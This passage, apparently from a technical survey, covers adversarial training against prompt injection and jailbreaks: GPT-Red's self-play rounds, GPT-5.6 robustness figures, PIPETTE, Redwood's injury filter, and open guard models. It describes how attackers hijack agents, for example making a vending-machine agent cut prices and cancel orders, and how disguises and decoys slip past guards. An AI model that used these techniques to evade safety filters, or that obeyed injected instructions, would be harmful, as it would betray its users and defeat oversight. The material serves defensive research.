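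Liu and colleagues also proved a guarantee for a simplified version of this game. Let r be the judge's score for an answer, from −1 to 1, and suppose that a plain refusal always scores 0. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The defender could always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium is at least 0. If any prompt led to a negative score, the attacker could do better by always using that prompt, so at equilibrium r ≥ 0 for every possible prompt.

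The guarantee is of limited use in practice. Training may never reach an equilibrium, and "safe" means only that the judge rates an answer as safe. A model that refused every request would also satisfy the guarantee.

Liu and colleagues started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed. They compared self-play with training the defender on a fixed set of attacks. Both kinds of training included ordinary conversations. On one set of adversarial requests, the attack success rate was 43.2% with the fixed attacks and 24.0% with self-play. But the self-play model answered only 80.6% of harmless requests written to look suspicious, compared with 89.4% for the model trained on fixed attacks and 99.2% for the starting model.

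After self-play training, MMLU accuracy fell only from 62.4% to 62.3%, but the score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 73.8% to 59.2%. With MixAT, too, knowledge scores held steady while the model became less useful in other ways.

Self-play also produced attacks that were 21.8% more diverse on a measure of how much sentences differ in meaning. An attacker that trained against a frozen defender instead settled on a few patterns, even when the starting requests had little in common.

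### One round of GPT-Red's training

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe self-play on a much larger scale, with separate models as attacker and defenders. One round works as follows:

1. **Choose a task and a defender.** The training program picks an ordinary task, along with its conversation and files, and one of the defender models. For example, a user might ask an agent to compare three hotels.
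2. **Choose an insertion point and a goal.** The attacker may change a single tool response, meaning the material an agent gets back when it runs a search, opens an email or calls another program. In some tasks it may change a few unprivileged files instead. Here it might control one hotel's description, with the goal of making the agent send the user's home address to an outside website.
3. **Let the attacker search.** GPT-Red typically sees the user's latest message and the original hotel description. It writes a draft, runs the defender on it and studies the result, which can include the defender's full record of reasoning and actions. It revises the draft until it is satisfied or runs out of time, then submits one final attack.
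4. **Reject invalid attacks.** Automated checks, some of them by language models, confirm that the attack stays within the rules, for instance on format or length. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. **Run the defender.** The program inserts the final attack and lets the defender continue from that point. It discards all the defender's earlier trial runs.
6. **Reward each side.** GPT-Red earns a reward if the agent sends the address. The defender earns one if it ignores the instruction and completes the hotel comparison.
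7. **Update both models** with reinforcement learning.

Under the validity check, GPT-Red cannot win by changing something a real outsider could not reach, such as the user's own instruction file for the agent. If an attack replaces an image in the original material, the new image must also preserve the facts needed for the task. Otherwise, the attacker could make the task impossible, and the defender would learn nothing useful from failing.

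The defender has to finish its task to win a round. Otherwise, the easiest way to resist attacks would be to stop whenever anything looked suspicious. The user would then get no hotel comparison, and anyone could disable an agent by planting a suspicious line on a web page. Both sides therefore lose the round if the agent keeps the address private but never compares the hotels.

Wallace and colleagues also trained GPT-Red on direct prompt injections, in which a chat user tries to override rules set by the developer or by OpenAI. The injections in the hotel example and in Atlas are indirect, because they arrive in material from a third party. Code can check many of the direct tasks, for example by testing whether the defender revealed a secret number. A smaller part of the training covered jailbreaks and used a scoring guide to measure how close the answer came to the most harmful one possible.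 The program rejected jailbreaks that already contained the forbidden content and only asked for it in another form, because the answer would give the attacker nothing new.

The search in step 3 makes a large difference to how often the attacker succeeds. Wallace and colleagues found that, with the same number of queries to a defender, an untrained attacker succeeded more often when it revised one attack than when it made independent attempts. The difference was clearest when the attacker had many queries.

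### Why GPT-Red trained against many defenders

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, because a model that has found one effective strategy gains little by looking for another. Wallace and colleagues therefore added more defenders, including ones that were strong against different kinds of attack, so that GPT-Red had to probe each one for its own weaknesses.

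To check that this worked, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of the attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks it found for each defender against the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, so the attacker had apparently learned to tailor them. The experiment does not measure how many distinct strategies the attacker had. The researchers judged that by reading examples, which they found highly varied.

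Continued learning by the defenders also matters. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well against it but worse against others. In a controlled experiment on direct injections, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model, a frozen model that could query the defender and revise its attacks, and a model that learned through self-play. The self-play defenders improved fastest and ended up the most robust. This experiment is the best evidence for self-play itself, because the production models differ in many other ways.

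For the full run, OpenAI started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained it against a set of defenders that included OpenAI's most robust earlier models. The run used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model, which makes it the largest safety training run yet documented. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red generated injections for GPT-5.6 after its own training was complete. GPT-5.6 trained on these injections mixed with its ordinary tasks.

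This adds no computation when people use GPT-5.6. OpenAI also keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys, so that outsiders cannot use its ability to attack. Self-RedTeam cannot make this separation because it uses the same weights for the attacker and the defender, although Liu and colleagues consider the risk minimal.

### GPT-Red compared with human attackers

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of a 2025 competition in which people had tried to inject instructions into AI agents. GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1, in scenarios and with goals that differed from those in its training. It found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, while the human red-teamers found one in 13%.

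Part of this gap comes from being able to test attacks on the defender and revise them. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human attackers when it wrote a single attack and did much better when it could test drafts on GPT-5.1. Training as an attacker added another large gain. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

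GPT-Red also succeeded against a deployed system, a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by an AI agent that talks to customers and sets prices. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each attempted ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but only GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks on the harder ones.

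### How robust GPT-5.6 became

The published results for GPT-5.6 range from near-perfect to slightly above 50%. Much of this difference comes from which attacks each test includes and how it counts them.

| Test | Attacks | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | GPT-Red, revising against the model | Attempts that succeeded | 0.05% (Sol) |
| Held-out exercise with indirect injections | GPT-Red, revising against the model | Attempts that succeeded | 3.77% (Sol), 3.32% (Terra), 2.94% (Luna) |
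| Fake chain-of-thought, a class of direct injection | Collected from a specialised attacker | Attacks resisted | 95.9% |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | Collected from GPT-Red | Cases in which the defender succeeded | Over 50%, up to 89% |
| 2025 competition | Written earlier by people | Attacks resisted | 100% |

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the exact figures for the held-out exercise and notes that they are not the probability of a breach in a real product. Wallace and colleagues put the result below 4%. They point out that the exercise leaves out the safeguards around the model, so real attackers should succeed less often.

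Both the 0.05% and the 3.77% are rates per attempt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines the rate as the number of successful attacks divided by the total number of queries to the defender, so every draft that fails before GPT-Red finds one that works lowers the rate. The 84% against GPT-5.1 is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found a working attack, so the fall from 84% to 3.77% does not measure the improvement.

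The held-out tests contain a much harder set of attacks. For one test, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also withheld one dataset from each area, such as web search, and excluded agentic coding entirely from GPT-5.6's injection training. GPT-5.6's success rates of 50% to 89% on these tests show that the training carried over to new situations, though far from completely.

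Some of the remaining failures may not be successful attacks. Wallace and colleagues note that grading errors and ambiguous tasks prevent any model from scoring 100% on some tests. During training, a defender succeeded only if it also completed its task. If these tests apply the same rule, some failures are unfinished tasks.

Results for a single class of attack can also differ greatly from the average. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attack that OpenAI calls fake chain-of-thought. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, but GPT-5.6's 4.1% failure rate is still about 80 times the 0.05% average for direct injections.

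GPT-5.6 resisted every attack from the 2025 competition. One attack had appeared to succeed, but a manual check showed that this was a grading error. However, the test was static, because people had written the attacks for earlier models. The adaptive tests used new scenarios, but the attacker was GPT-Red, and GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. An equally capable attacker that GPT-5.6 had not trained against would be a stronger test.

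The system card also includes scores on known injections, some of which OpenAI had strengthened. For attacks through connectors, which link a model to services such as email and calendars, the score rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to 1.000 for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For stronger attacks through search and function calls, it rose from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.697 for GPT-5.4 and 0.910 for Sol.

It is hard to say how much of this improvement GPT-Red caused, because Wallace and colleagues compare GPT-5.6 with older models and not with a version of itself trained without GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.1 is a reasonable baseline because it came before OpenAI began training its models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, which started with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues, or with GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in much more than their training against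 injections.

The gains did not clearly extend to jailbreaks. In OpenAI's test of the model without its safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5. GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks, multi-message attacks and images, and Wallace and colleagues plan to expand its training on all three. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and it relies on both classifiers and the model's training to stop them.

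### When more attacks make a weaker defence

An attacker with a high success rate may still produce attacks that are poor training material. In November 2026, He, Wang and colleagues tested this in *PIPETTE* with two published attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith. They ran both against two small open models on 560 practice tasks and collected every injection that worked.

They then retrained the models on each collection in one of two ways. With reinforcement learning, the model earned a reward for completing the user's task without carrying out the injected one. With supervised fine-tuning, it learned to copy the actions that the original model took on the same task without an injection. They tested the models on 40 new tasks with three attacks absent from training, two of them adaptive. The table gives the highest of the three attack success rates, with the number of training attacks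 in brackets. The last column shows the results for He and colleagues' own generator.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (4,282) | 47.5% (7,132) | 20.0% (8,299) |
| Qwen3 4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% (4,282) | 12.5% (7,132) | 2.5% (8,299) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (1,671) | 27.5% (1,783) | 10.0% (2,112) |
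| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% (1,671) | 20.0% (1,783) | 5.0% (2,112) |

PISmith had succeeded on 68.75% of the practice tasks with Qwen3 4B, about twice RL-Hammer's 33.39%. But in three of the four comparisons, agents trained on PISmith's larger collection were easier to hijack than those trained on RL-Hammer's.

The only large difference is in the first row, where attacks succeeded on 19 of the 40 tasks with PISmith's collection and 11 with RL-Hammer's. The other three comparisons differ by one or two tasks, which could easily be chance. The tasks were also unusually hard to defend, because He and colleagues chose ones on which simple attacks had already succeeded against the unprotected Qwen model (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). The experiment is good evidence that more successful attacks do not guarantee a better defence, but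 it does little to show that they usually make the defence worse.

He and colleagues suspect that the generators repeated themselves. Both include some incentive for variety, but it depends on an attack's wording, not its strategy, so a generator can satisfy it by rephrasing the same idea. An agent that trains on thousands of rephrasings may learn to resist one strategy and remain vulnerable to others.

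To measure this, He and colleagues had a language model describe the strategies in each successful attack. They converted the descriptions into lists of numbers and used a standard mathematical technique to reduce them to a small dictionary of basic strategies. A language model then scored how fully the dictionary covered a new attack, from 0 for an entirely new strategy to 1 for a familiar one. For RL-Hammer's attacks on Qwen3 4B, the dictionary's average score on attacks from an unseen family levelled off at about 0.20. For PISmith's attacks, the score stayed flat or drifted down.

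PIPETTE uses the same measure as a reward. Its attacker earns an extra

success × (1 − E),

where success is 1 if the attack works and 0 otherwise, and E is the dictionary's score for it. A working attack with a familiar strategy earns almost no bonus, and neither does a strange one that fails. The program rebuilds the dictionary at regular intervals, because otherwise the attacker could find one new strategy and collect the bonus for it indefinitely. It also keeps the old entries, so that returning to an earlier strategy does not pay. With this reward, the score on the unseen attacks eventually reached about 0.60.

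PIPETTE produced the largest collection of attacks and the lowest success rates in every row, so a large training set is not harmful in itself. Its advantage most likely comes from the variety of its attacks, although He and colleagues note that the three collections also differ in size and in how the attacks were sampled.

GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, which makes it a useful tester, but a repetitive attacker could achieve the same rate. GPT-5.6's performance on held-out attacks and in agentic coding is better evidence that the training attacks were varied enough. Training GPT-Red against many defenders favors varied strategies, and Wallace and colleagues had seen the same kind of repetition when they used only one defender. They did not publish a measure of strategic variety that would allow a comparison with PIPETTE.

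### The effect on ordinary tasks

A model can become harder to attack by becoming less capable or refusing more harmless requests. OpenAI acknowledges this in its announcement and says it tested GPT-5.6 for general capability and over-refusal. It concludes that "all normal capabilities remain unaffected", but gives no scores. Wallace and colleagues also say they set out to measure over-refusal, but they report only robustness results.

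Other scores in the system card don't show whether adversarial training made GPT-5.6 Sol less capable. The model scored 60.5 on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical assistance, compared with 51.8 for GPT-5.5, but a newer model can improve overall and still lose some capability to adversarial training. Only a comparison of the model trained with and without GPT-Red's attacks would isolate the effect.

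OpenAI rewarded the model for completing the task, which makes its claim plausible. But He and colleagues used a similar reward, and their models still became worse at ordinary work. On 97 tasks without any attack, the original Qwen3 4B completed 61.86%. After reinforcement learning with RL-Hammer's attacks, it completed 54.64%, and after training with PISmith's, 60.82%. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 40.21% to 29.90% with RL-Hammer's attacks and 25.77% with PISmith's. Supervised fine-tuning lowered both models' scores more than reinforcement learning did, and reduced Llama's to about 16%.

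One possible reason is that the agent is rewarded only at the end. An agent that ignores an injection but gives up on the task scores zero, the same as one that obeys the injection, so the score doesn't show which step went wrong.

He and colleagues addressed this in PIPETTE's second stage, which trains the defender. The agent learns to check whether new material contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. Training also judges every token the agent writes. Because the developer knows exactly where the injection is, the program can calculate how likely the agent would have been to write the token y after a note telling it to ignore the injection, and after a note telling it to obey. The token's score is

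log [ p(y | ignore) / p(y | obey) ].

A positive score means the token fits the user's task better than the attacker's, and training makes such tokens more likely. The agent never sees these notes when in use. With this method, Qwen3 4B completed 64.95% of the ordinary tasks and Llama 3.1 8B completed 41.24%, slightly more than before adversarial training.

Two larger models each completed one fewer of the 97 tasks than before. One was GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model already trained in which instructions to prioritise. The stronger of the two adaptive attacks succeeded on 92.5% of the 40 test tasks before PIPETTE and 10% after. The attacker was a small model with no specific instructions for defeating PIPETTE, so GPT-Red would probably do better.

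GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes it as significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that the model handles harmful requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones.

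## Training the filter itself: Redwood's violence filter and open guard models

A safety classifier is also a neural network, so an attacker can look for harmful text that it scores as harmless, and a developer can then train it on those examples. A classifier's job is simpler than GPT-5.6's because it only has to label text correctly, not complete a user's task. But attacks on it have no perturbation budget like the one for CIFAR-10, so the attacker may change every word as long as the text is still harmful.

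### Redwood's injury filter

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test of this idea at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A language model trained on fan fiction took three sentences of a story and generated a fourth. A classifier with 304 million weights estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced a physical injury to a character. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another. Injuries stood in for the catastrophic mistakes that a more powerful system must never make, and people could recognise injuries without special training.

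The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled story snippets, about 10% of which contained an injury. Three rounds of attack and retraining followed:

1. Contractors wrote examples by hand. They could submit one if they believed it contained an injury and the classifier scored it below 5%. This produced 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these examples, and the researchers kept the 5 to 10 paraphrases of each that still got past the classifier, 12,514 in all.
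3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements, listing first those that would lower it most. This added 4,904 examples.

Contractors labelled every example before the researchers trained on it, and found real injuries in only 46% of the handwritten ones and 21% of the paraphrases.

Contractors took an average of 20 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier unaided and 13 minutes with the tool. For the final classifier, these times roughly doubled to 44 and 26 minutes, although the 44-minute average is imprecise (95% confidence interval 31 to 67 minutes).

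The filter discarded any sentence with an estimated injury probability above about 0.2%, a much lower threshold than the 5% used in the attack rounds. At this threshold, it rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, both before and after adversarial training. This hardly affected the quality of the stories. When people compared filtered and unfiltered sentences, they preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time, and 50% would have meant no loss. A story generator can tolerate this many false positives because it can always propose another sentence, but a chat service cannot reject a quarter of its users' harmless requests.

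In September 2022, Redwood Research published a follow-up that called the tone of its first announcement too positive. Using the same rewriting tool, a researcher had taken about 40 minutes to produce a sentence describing a sudden, graphic death, which the classifier scored at 0.10%. Training had not covered such blatant cases because the contractors had been pushing scores as low as they could, which led them to write about borderline injuries. They could also reuse simple tricks, because the researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples.

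Redwood Research suspected that the classifier had mainly learned to recognise the style of its attackers' examples and flag similar text more readily. The results on ordinary stories fit this explanation, since the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. But the original missed so few that the test could hardly have shown an improvement.

### How an open guard model works

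The injury classifier enforced a single rule learned from labels, whereas a guard model enforces a whole policy, usually a list of forbidden categories with definitions. It receives the policy, the conversation and an instruction to judge either the latest prompt or the latest response, and returns a verdict. Most guard models are fine-tuned language models, so the verdict is the next word they generate, such as "unsafe". Operators can make the filter stricter or looser by setting a threshold on that word's probability.

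Operators can check prompts, responses or both. According to Meta's documentation for Llama Guard 4 12B, a 2025 guard model with 12 billion weights, checking prompts catches harmful requests before the main model answers. Checking responses gives the main model a chance to handle a risky request safely, so the filter steps in only if the answer is unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking prompts prevented more violations but also raised the refusal rate more.

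Llama Guard 4 sorts unsafe content into 14 fixed categories, from violent crimes to false information about voting. It outputs "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the categories violated. Meta warns that some categories, such as defamation, can require up-to-date facts that the model may not have.

Fixed categories suit only operators whose rules match the developer's. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, adds a third label, "controversial", for content that some operators would allow and others would not. The operator treats such content as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. To find examples, the team split its training data in half. On each half, it trained one model with extra safe examples and another with extra unsafe ones, then applied both to the other half. It labeled examples controversial when the two models disagreed.

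Most guard models judge a response only once it is complete, by which time the user may have read it. So Qwen3Guard also comes in a streaming version that classifies each token as the main model writes it. Training this version required knowing where a response first becomes harmful. To find this, the Qwen Team had several language models continue each response from every point in it. They counted the response as unsafe from the first point at which at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a separate judge found the text so far unsafe. The filter flags a response only after two suspicious tokens in a row, which prevents many false alarms. In about 86% of 813 test responses, the first flag fell in the sentence that people had marked as the first unsafe one.

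OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard labels content using a policy that the operator writes and supplies with each piece of content, rather than a built-in one. The model reasons through the policy before giving its label. The operator can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach for subtle harms, for developers with too few examples to train a classifier, and for cases where a well-explained label matters more than a fast one.

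### Accuracy and false positives

Developers usually report guard models' accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of harmful items that the model flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A model with 60% precision and 80% recall has an F1 score of about 69%. The table gives scores on two public sets of prompts, ToxicChat and a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022. The Qwen Team measured the scores in the first four rows. The scores in the last two rows come from OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025).

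| Guard model | ToxicChat | OpenAI moderation set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 51.3% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 68.9% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, streaming, loose | 80.1% | 80.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 79.9% | 82.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120B | 79.3% | 82.9% |

These differences partly reflect how well each model's policy matches the labels. Switching Qwen3Guard from strict to loose mode raises its score by more than 12 points on both sets. On Aegis, which has stricter labels, the same switch lowers its score from 91.4% to 76.0%. OpenAI could also give its models policies adapted to each test. Meta publishes no comparisons with competitors' models, saying that they follow different policies.

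The choice of mode also inflates Qwen3Guard's main result, an average F1 of 90.0% on seven sets of English prompts, because the Qwen Team used whichever mode scored higher on each set. With a single mode throughout, the average is about 86%, slightly below the 87.0% of PolyGuard, an earlier guard model. An operator can choose the mode that suits its own policy, but must know in advance which one that is.

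Applying several policies at once is much harder. In an internal OpenAI test that counted an answer as correct only if every label was right, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the open model it was built from and 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than a model reasoning from a policy.

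### Moderating images

Llama Guard 4 can also judge conversations that contain several images, while gpt-oss-safeguard handles only text. Meta reports these results for judging responses on its own test set:

| Content | Recall | False positives | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% | 61% |
| Seven other languages | 43% | 3% | 51% |
| One image | 41% | 9% | 38% |
| Several images | 61% | 9% | 52% |

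The model missed more than half of the harmful responses in conversations with one image, and 11% is a high false-positive rate for a service whose traffic is almost all harmless. But these figures may reflect the difficulty of the test as much as the quality of the model. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision* reports F1 scores of 70% to 99.5% for the previous image model, depending on the category. On the newer test, that same model scored about 30% with one image, 8 points below its successor. Both tests covered responses and were internal to Meta, so the newer one was presumably much harder.

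Meta gives no results for Llama Guard 4 on images altered by an attacker. The model uses the same image encoder as two of Meta's chat models. Attacks on chat models with undefended encoders succeed with very small changes to an image. A guard model with such an encoder could fail in the same way, and the same altered image might fool both the guard and the chat model.

### The cost of running a guard

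Llama Guard 4 runs on a single GPU. A guard model's accuracy does not depend strongly on its size. Qwen3Guard's smallest version has 0.6 billion weights, less than a tenth as many as the largest, but its average F1 on English prompts is only about two points lower.

Checking a response while the main model is still writing takes more computation unless the guard is designed for it. The Qwen Team compared the streaming version of its guard with the ordinary one, which had to reread the whole response so far every 32 tokens. For a response of 1,024 tokens, the ordinary version would read almost 17,000 tokens in total, over 16 times as many as the streaming version, which reads each token once but is about two points less accurate.

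A model that reasons before each verdict is slower still. OpenAI's internal version takes too much computing power to run on everything, so smaller classifiers choose which content it examines. Its verdict sometimes comes after the user has received the answer. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that this reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some of OpenAI's launches.

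### Reworded and adversarial prompts

Benchmark scores overstate how well guard models handle unfamiliar wording. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten open guard models on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts put a harmful request in a professional or research setting.

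| Guard model | Published prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |

Young's totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful published prompts but only about a third of the harmful new ones, so its fall is not explained by the much larger number of harmless prompts in the published set. Qwen3Guard may have seen the published prompts in training, although Young cannot prove this. WildGuard fell by 46 points even though its developers had included adversarial examples in its training data (*Reflect-Guard*, 2026).

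The new prompts are a small sample, and Young wrote them expecting them to be difficult. Some of the failures are debatable. For example, the guards were supposed to block a prompt asking what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, a question that many operators would want their assistant to answer. Young recommends choosing guard models by how little their accuracy drops, but the accuracy of a model that guessed at random would not drop at all. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop in the test, and it was right only about half the time on either set.

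Two of the models sometimes answered the harmful request instead of classifying it. Nemotron did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. A guard model can be vulnerable to prompt injection too, because it has to read the attacker's text. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard as a chat assistant, a use it advises against, the smaller version resisted 51.2% of users' attempts to override the operator's instructions, compared with 63.9% for the model it was built from. The rate could be different when the model is classifying.

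Young's prompts were static, but *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced an adaptive attacker that disguises a request, observes whether the guard flags it, and changes or combines disguises after each failure. Qwen3Guard flagged 98.2% of HarmBench's harmful requests as written. The attacker, allowed up to 60 attempts per request, got 99.7% of these requests past the guard, in fewer than three attempts on average. The test shows only that the guard failed, and the chat model behind it might still have refused, or failed to understand, some of the disguised requests.

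### Adversarial training of guard models

Qi and colleagues then used this attacker to retrain Qwen3Guard. For each training prompt x with label y, harmful or harmless, the attacker searches for a disguised version x̃ that the guard G labels wrongly. Training minimises

L(G(x̃), y) + L(G(x), y),

so the guard learns from the disguised prompt without forgetting the plain one. The attacker keeps adding new disguises and adjusting to the guard as it improves.

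Average recall on nine sets of harmful prompts rose from 84.7% to 95.0%. Training on the same number of examples from a fixed collection of attacks reached only 89.6%. The success rate of attack families that Qi and colleagues had kept out of training fell from 54% to 26% as the attacker's collection grew from 50 disguises to 200, but only to 49% when the collection stayed at 50. As with PIPETTE's injections, training on a wider variety of attacks gave better protection against unfamiliar ones.

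The attacker disguises harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, because otherwise the guard could learn to treat the disguise as a sign of harm. Redwood suspected a similar problem with its injury classifier. When Qi and colleagues left the harmless prompts undisguised, the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the guard passed fell from 80.0% to 59.0%. On a set of everyday questions about physical objects, it fell from 98.8% to 81.5%. Recall rose in both cases, so a developer who looked only at recall would have preferred the worse guard.

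*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) tests training against a narrower weakness, in which added text leads the guard to judge a harmless decoy instead of the real content. Marking the boundaries of the real content did not help by itself, because an untrained guard ignored the marks. Training cut the share of successful attacks from 69.4% to between 0.7% and 1.4%, even with decoys the guard had not seen, but this result covers only the families of attack used in training. Two defences that needed no training stopped those families completely but missed about 23% of attacks from other families.

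Training the guard raised its false-positive rate only slightly, from 0.2% to 0.7% on harmless texts that contained a harmless decoy. The method uses the original guard's scores as training targets to keep the guard's behaviour on ordinary text the same, much as FARE does with image embeddings. Ordinary adversarial training with harmful and harmless labels produced a classifier that was more accurate overall but missed harmful material placed at the end of a text.

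### When the weights are public

Anyone who runs an open chat model can leave out the guard, raise its threshold or rewrite its policy. Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard have permissive Apache 2.0 licences, and Llama Guard 4's licence also allows modification.

Public weights also help people who attack a service from outside. If they know or guess which guard it uses, they can run a copy locally and test as many prompts as they like without the service noticing and closing their account. They can also calculate the guard's gradients, which help show which words influence its output. Redwood's rewriting tool used its classifier's gradients to highlight such words, and the tool cut the time contractors needed by more than a third. An operator can make practice on the public copy less useful by retraining a private copy of the guard, although attacks often transfer between similar models.

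The same access also helps defenders. Qi and colleagues could retrain Qwen3Guard because Alibaba had released it. Commercial filters' terms of service restrict adversarial testing, so Young left them out of the comparison, and outsiders know less about how they fail.

Developers can also use a guard to train a chat model, so that some of the protection remains when the guard isn't running. The Qwen Team did this with Qwen3 4B, using reinforcement learning on harmful prompts, many of them adversarial. When the guard's verdict was the only reward, another model judged 99.7% of the responses safe, but Qwen3 4B refused 96.6% of requests. A reward that also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals raised the share of safe responses from 47.5% to 86.5% and lowered the refusal rate from 12.9% to 5.3%. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 41.7% to 40.8%, or from 55.9%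 to 51.2% when the model reasoned before answering.

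## Constitutional Classifiers: filtering inputs, outputs and activations

Anthropic does not release the weights of its Claude models, so it can run safety classifiers that users cannot switch off or copy to practice attacks on. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In January 2026, Anthropic published a redesign that costs far less to run.

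Both systems are aimed at universal jailbreaks, because a person without scientific training would need reliable answers to many questions, not just one. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a project of 50 steps that must all succeed. They assume a 95% chance of completing a step with fully detailed help and 50% with half the detail. Their most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six questions out of ten, so they assume full detail for 60% of steps and half the detail for the rest. The average chance per step is then

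0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

The chance of completing all 50 steps falls from about 8% (0.95^50) to about 0.0002% (0.77^50). A real attacker could notice a failed step and ask again, so the true reduction is probably much smaller.

### Training data from a written constitution

The constitution lists, in ordinary language, the kinds of content that are allowed and forbidden. The version for chemical weapons forbids help with obtaining, producing or weaponising the most tightly restricted chemicals. It allows dozens of other topics, such as household chemicals, school chemistry and laboratory safety. It also allows some harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as how to counterfeit money, because this classifier is meant to block only chemical-weapons content and Claude's own training covers other harms.

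Anthropic turns the list into training data as follows:

1. A language model trained to help with any request, even a harmful one, writes requests in every category.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Programs vary the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or applying known jailbreaking techniques, separately and in combination.
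4. Anthropic adds harmless conversations collected from contractors, to reduce false positives.

For an early prototype, Anthropic also used a language model to generate new attacks from descriptions of known ones. It left these attacks out of the later version because the accompanying "harmless" examples were too close to forbidden content, which made it harder for the classifier to distinguish the two.

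Classifiers need training examples from the allowed categories as well as the forbidden ones. When Sharma and colleagues left out the harmless examples generated from the constitution, robustness dropped sharply at the same limit on false positives. A classifier trained on few harmless chemistry questions gives many of them high scores, so the developer has to raise the threshold to stay within the limit, and the classifier then catches fewer attacks.

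Anthropic can respond to a new threat by editing the constitution, generating new data and retraining the classifier. This is slower than editing the policy of a guard model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, but the retrained classifier does not have to reason through a policy every time it runs.

### Separate classifiers for prompts and answers

Anthropic made both classifiers by fine-tuning language models. The input classifier processes the prompt and outputs its classification as the next word, as most guard models do. It also blocks prompts in which a user tries to agree on a code with Claude, whatever the code is for, because the output classifier could not interpret an answer written in it.

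The output classifier reads only the answer and estimates after every token whether the full answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes the threshold, the system stops the answer there. Let p_t be the estimate after token t. During training, the prediction that is compared with the correct label is

(1 − ω) · p_t + ω · max over s ≤ t of p_s,

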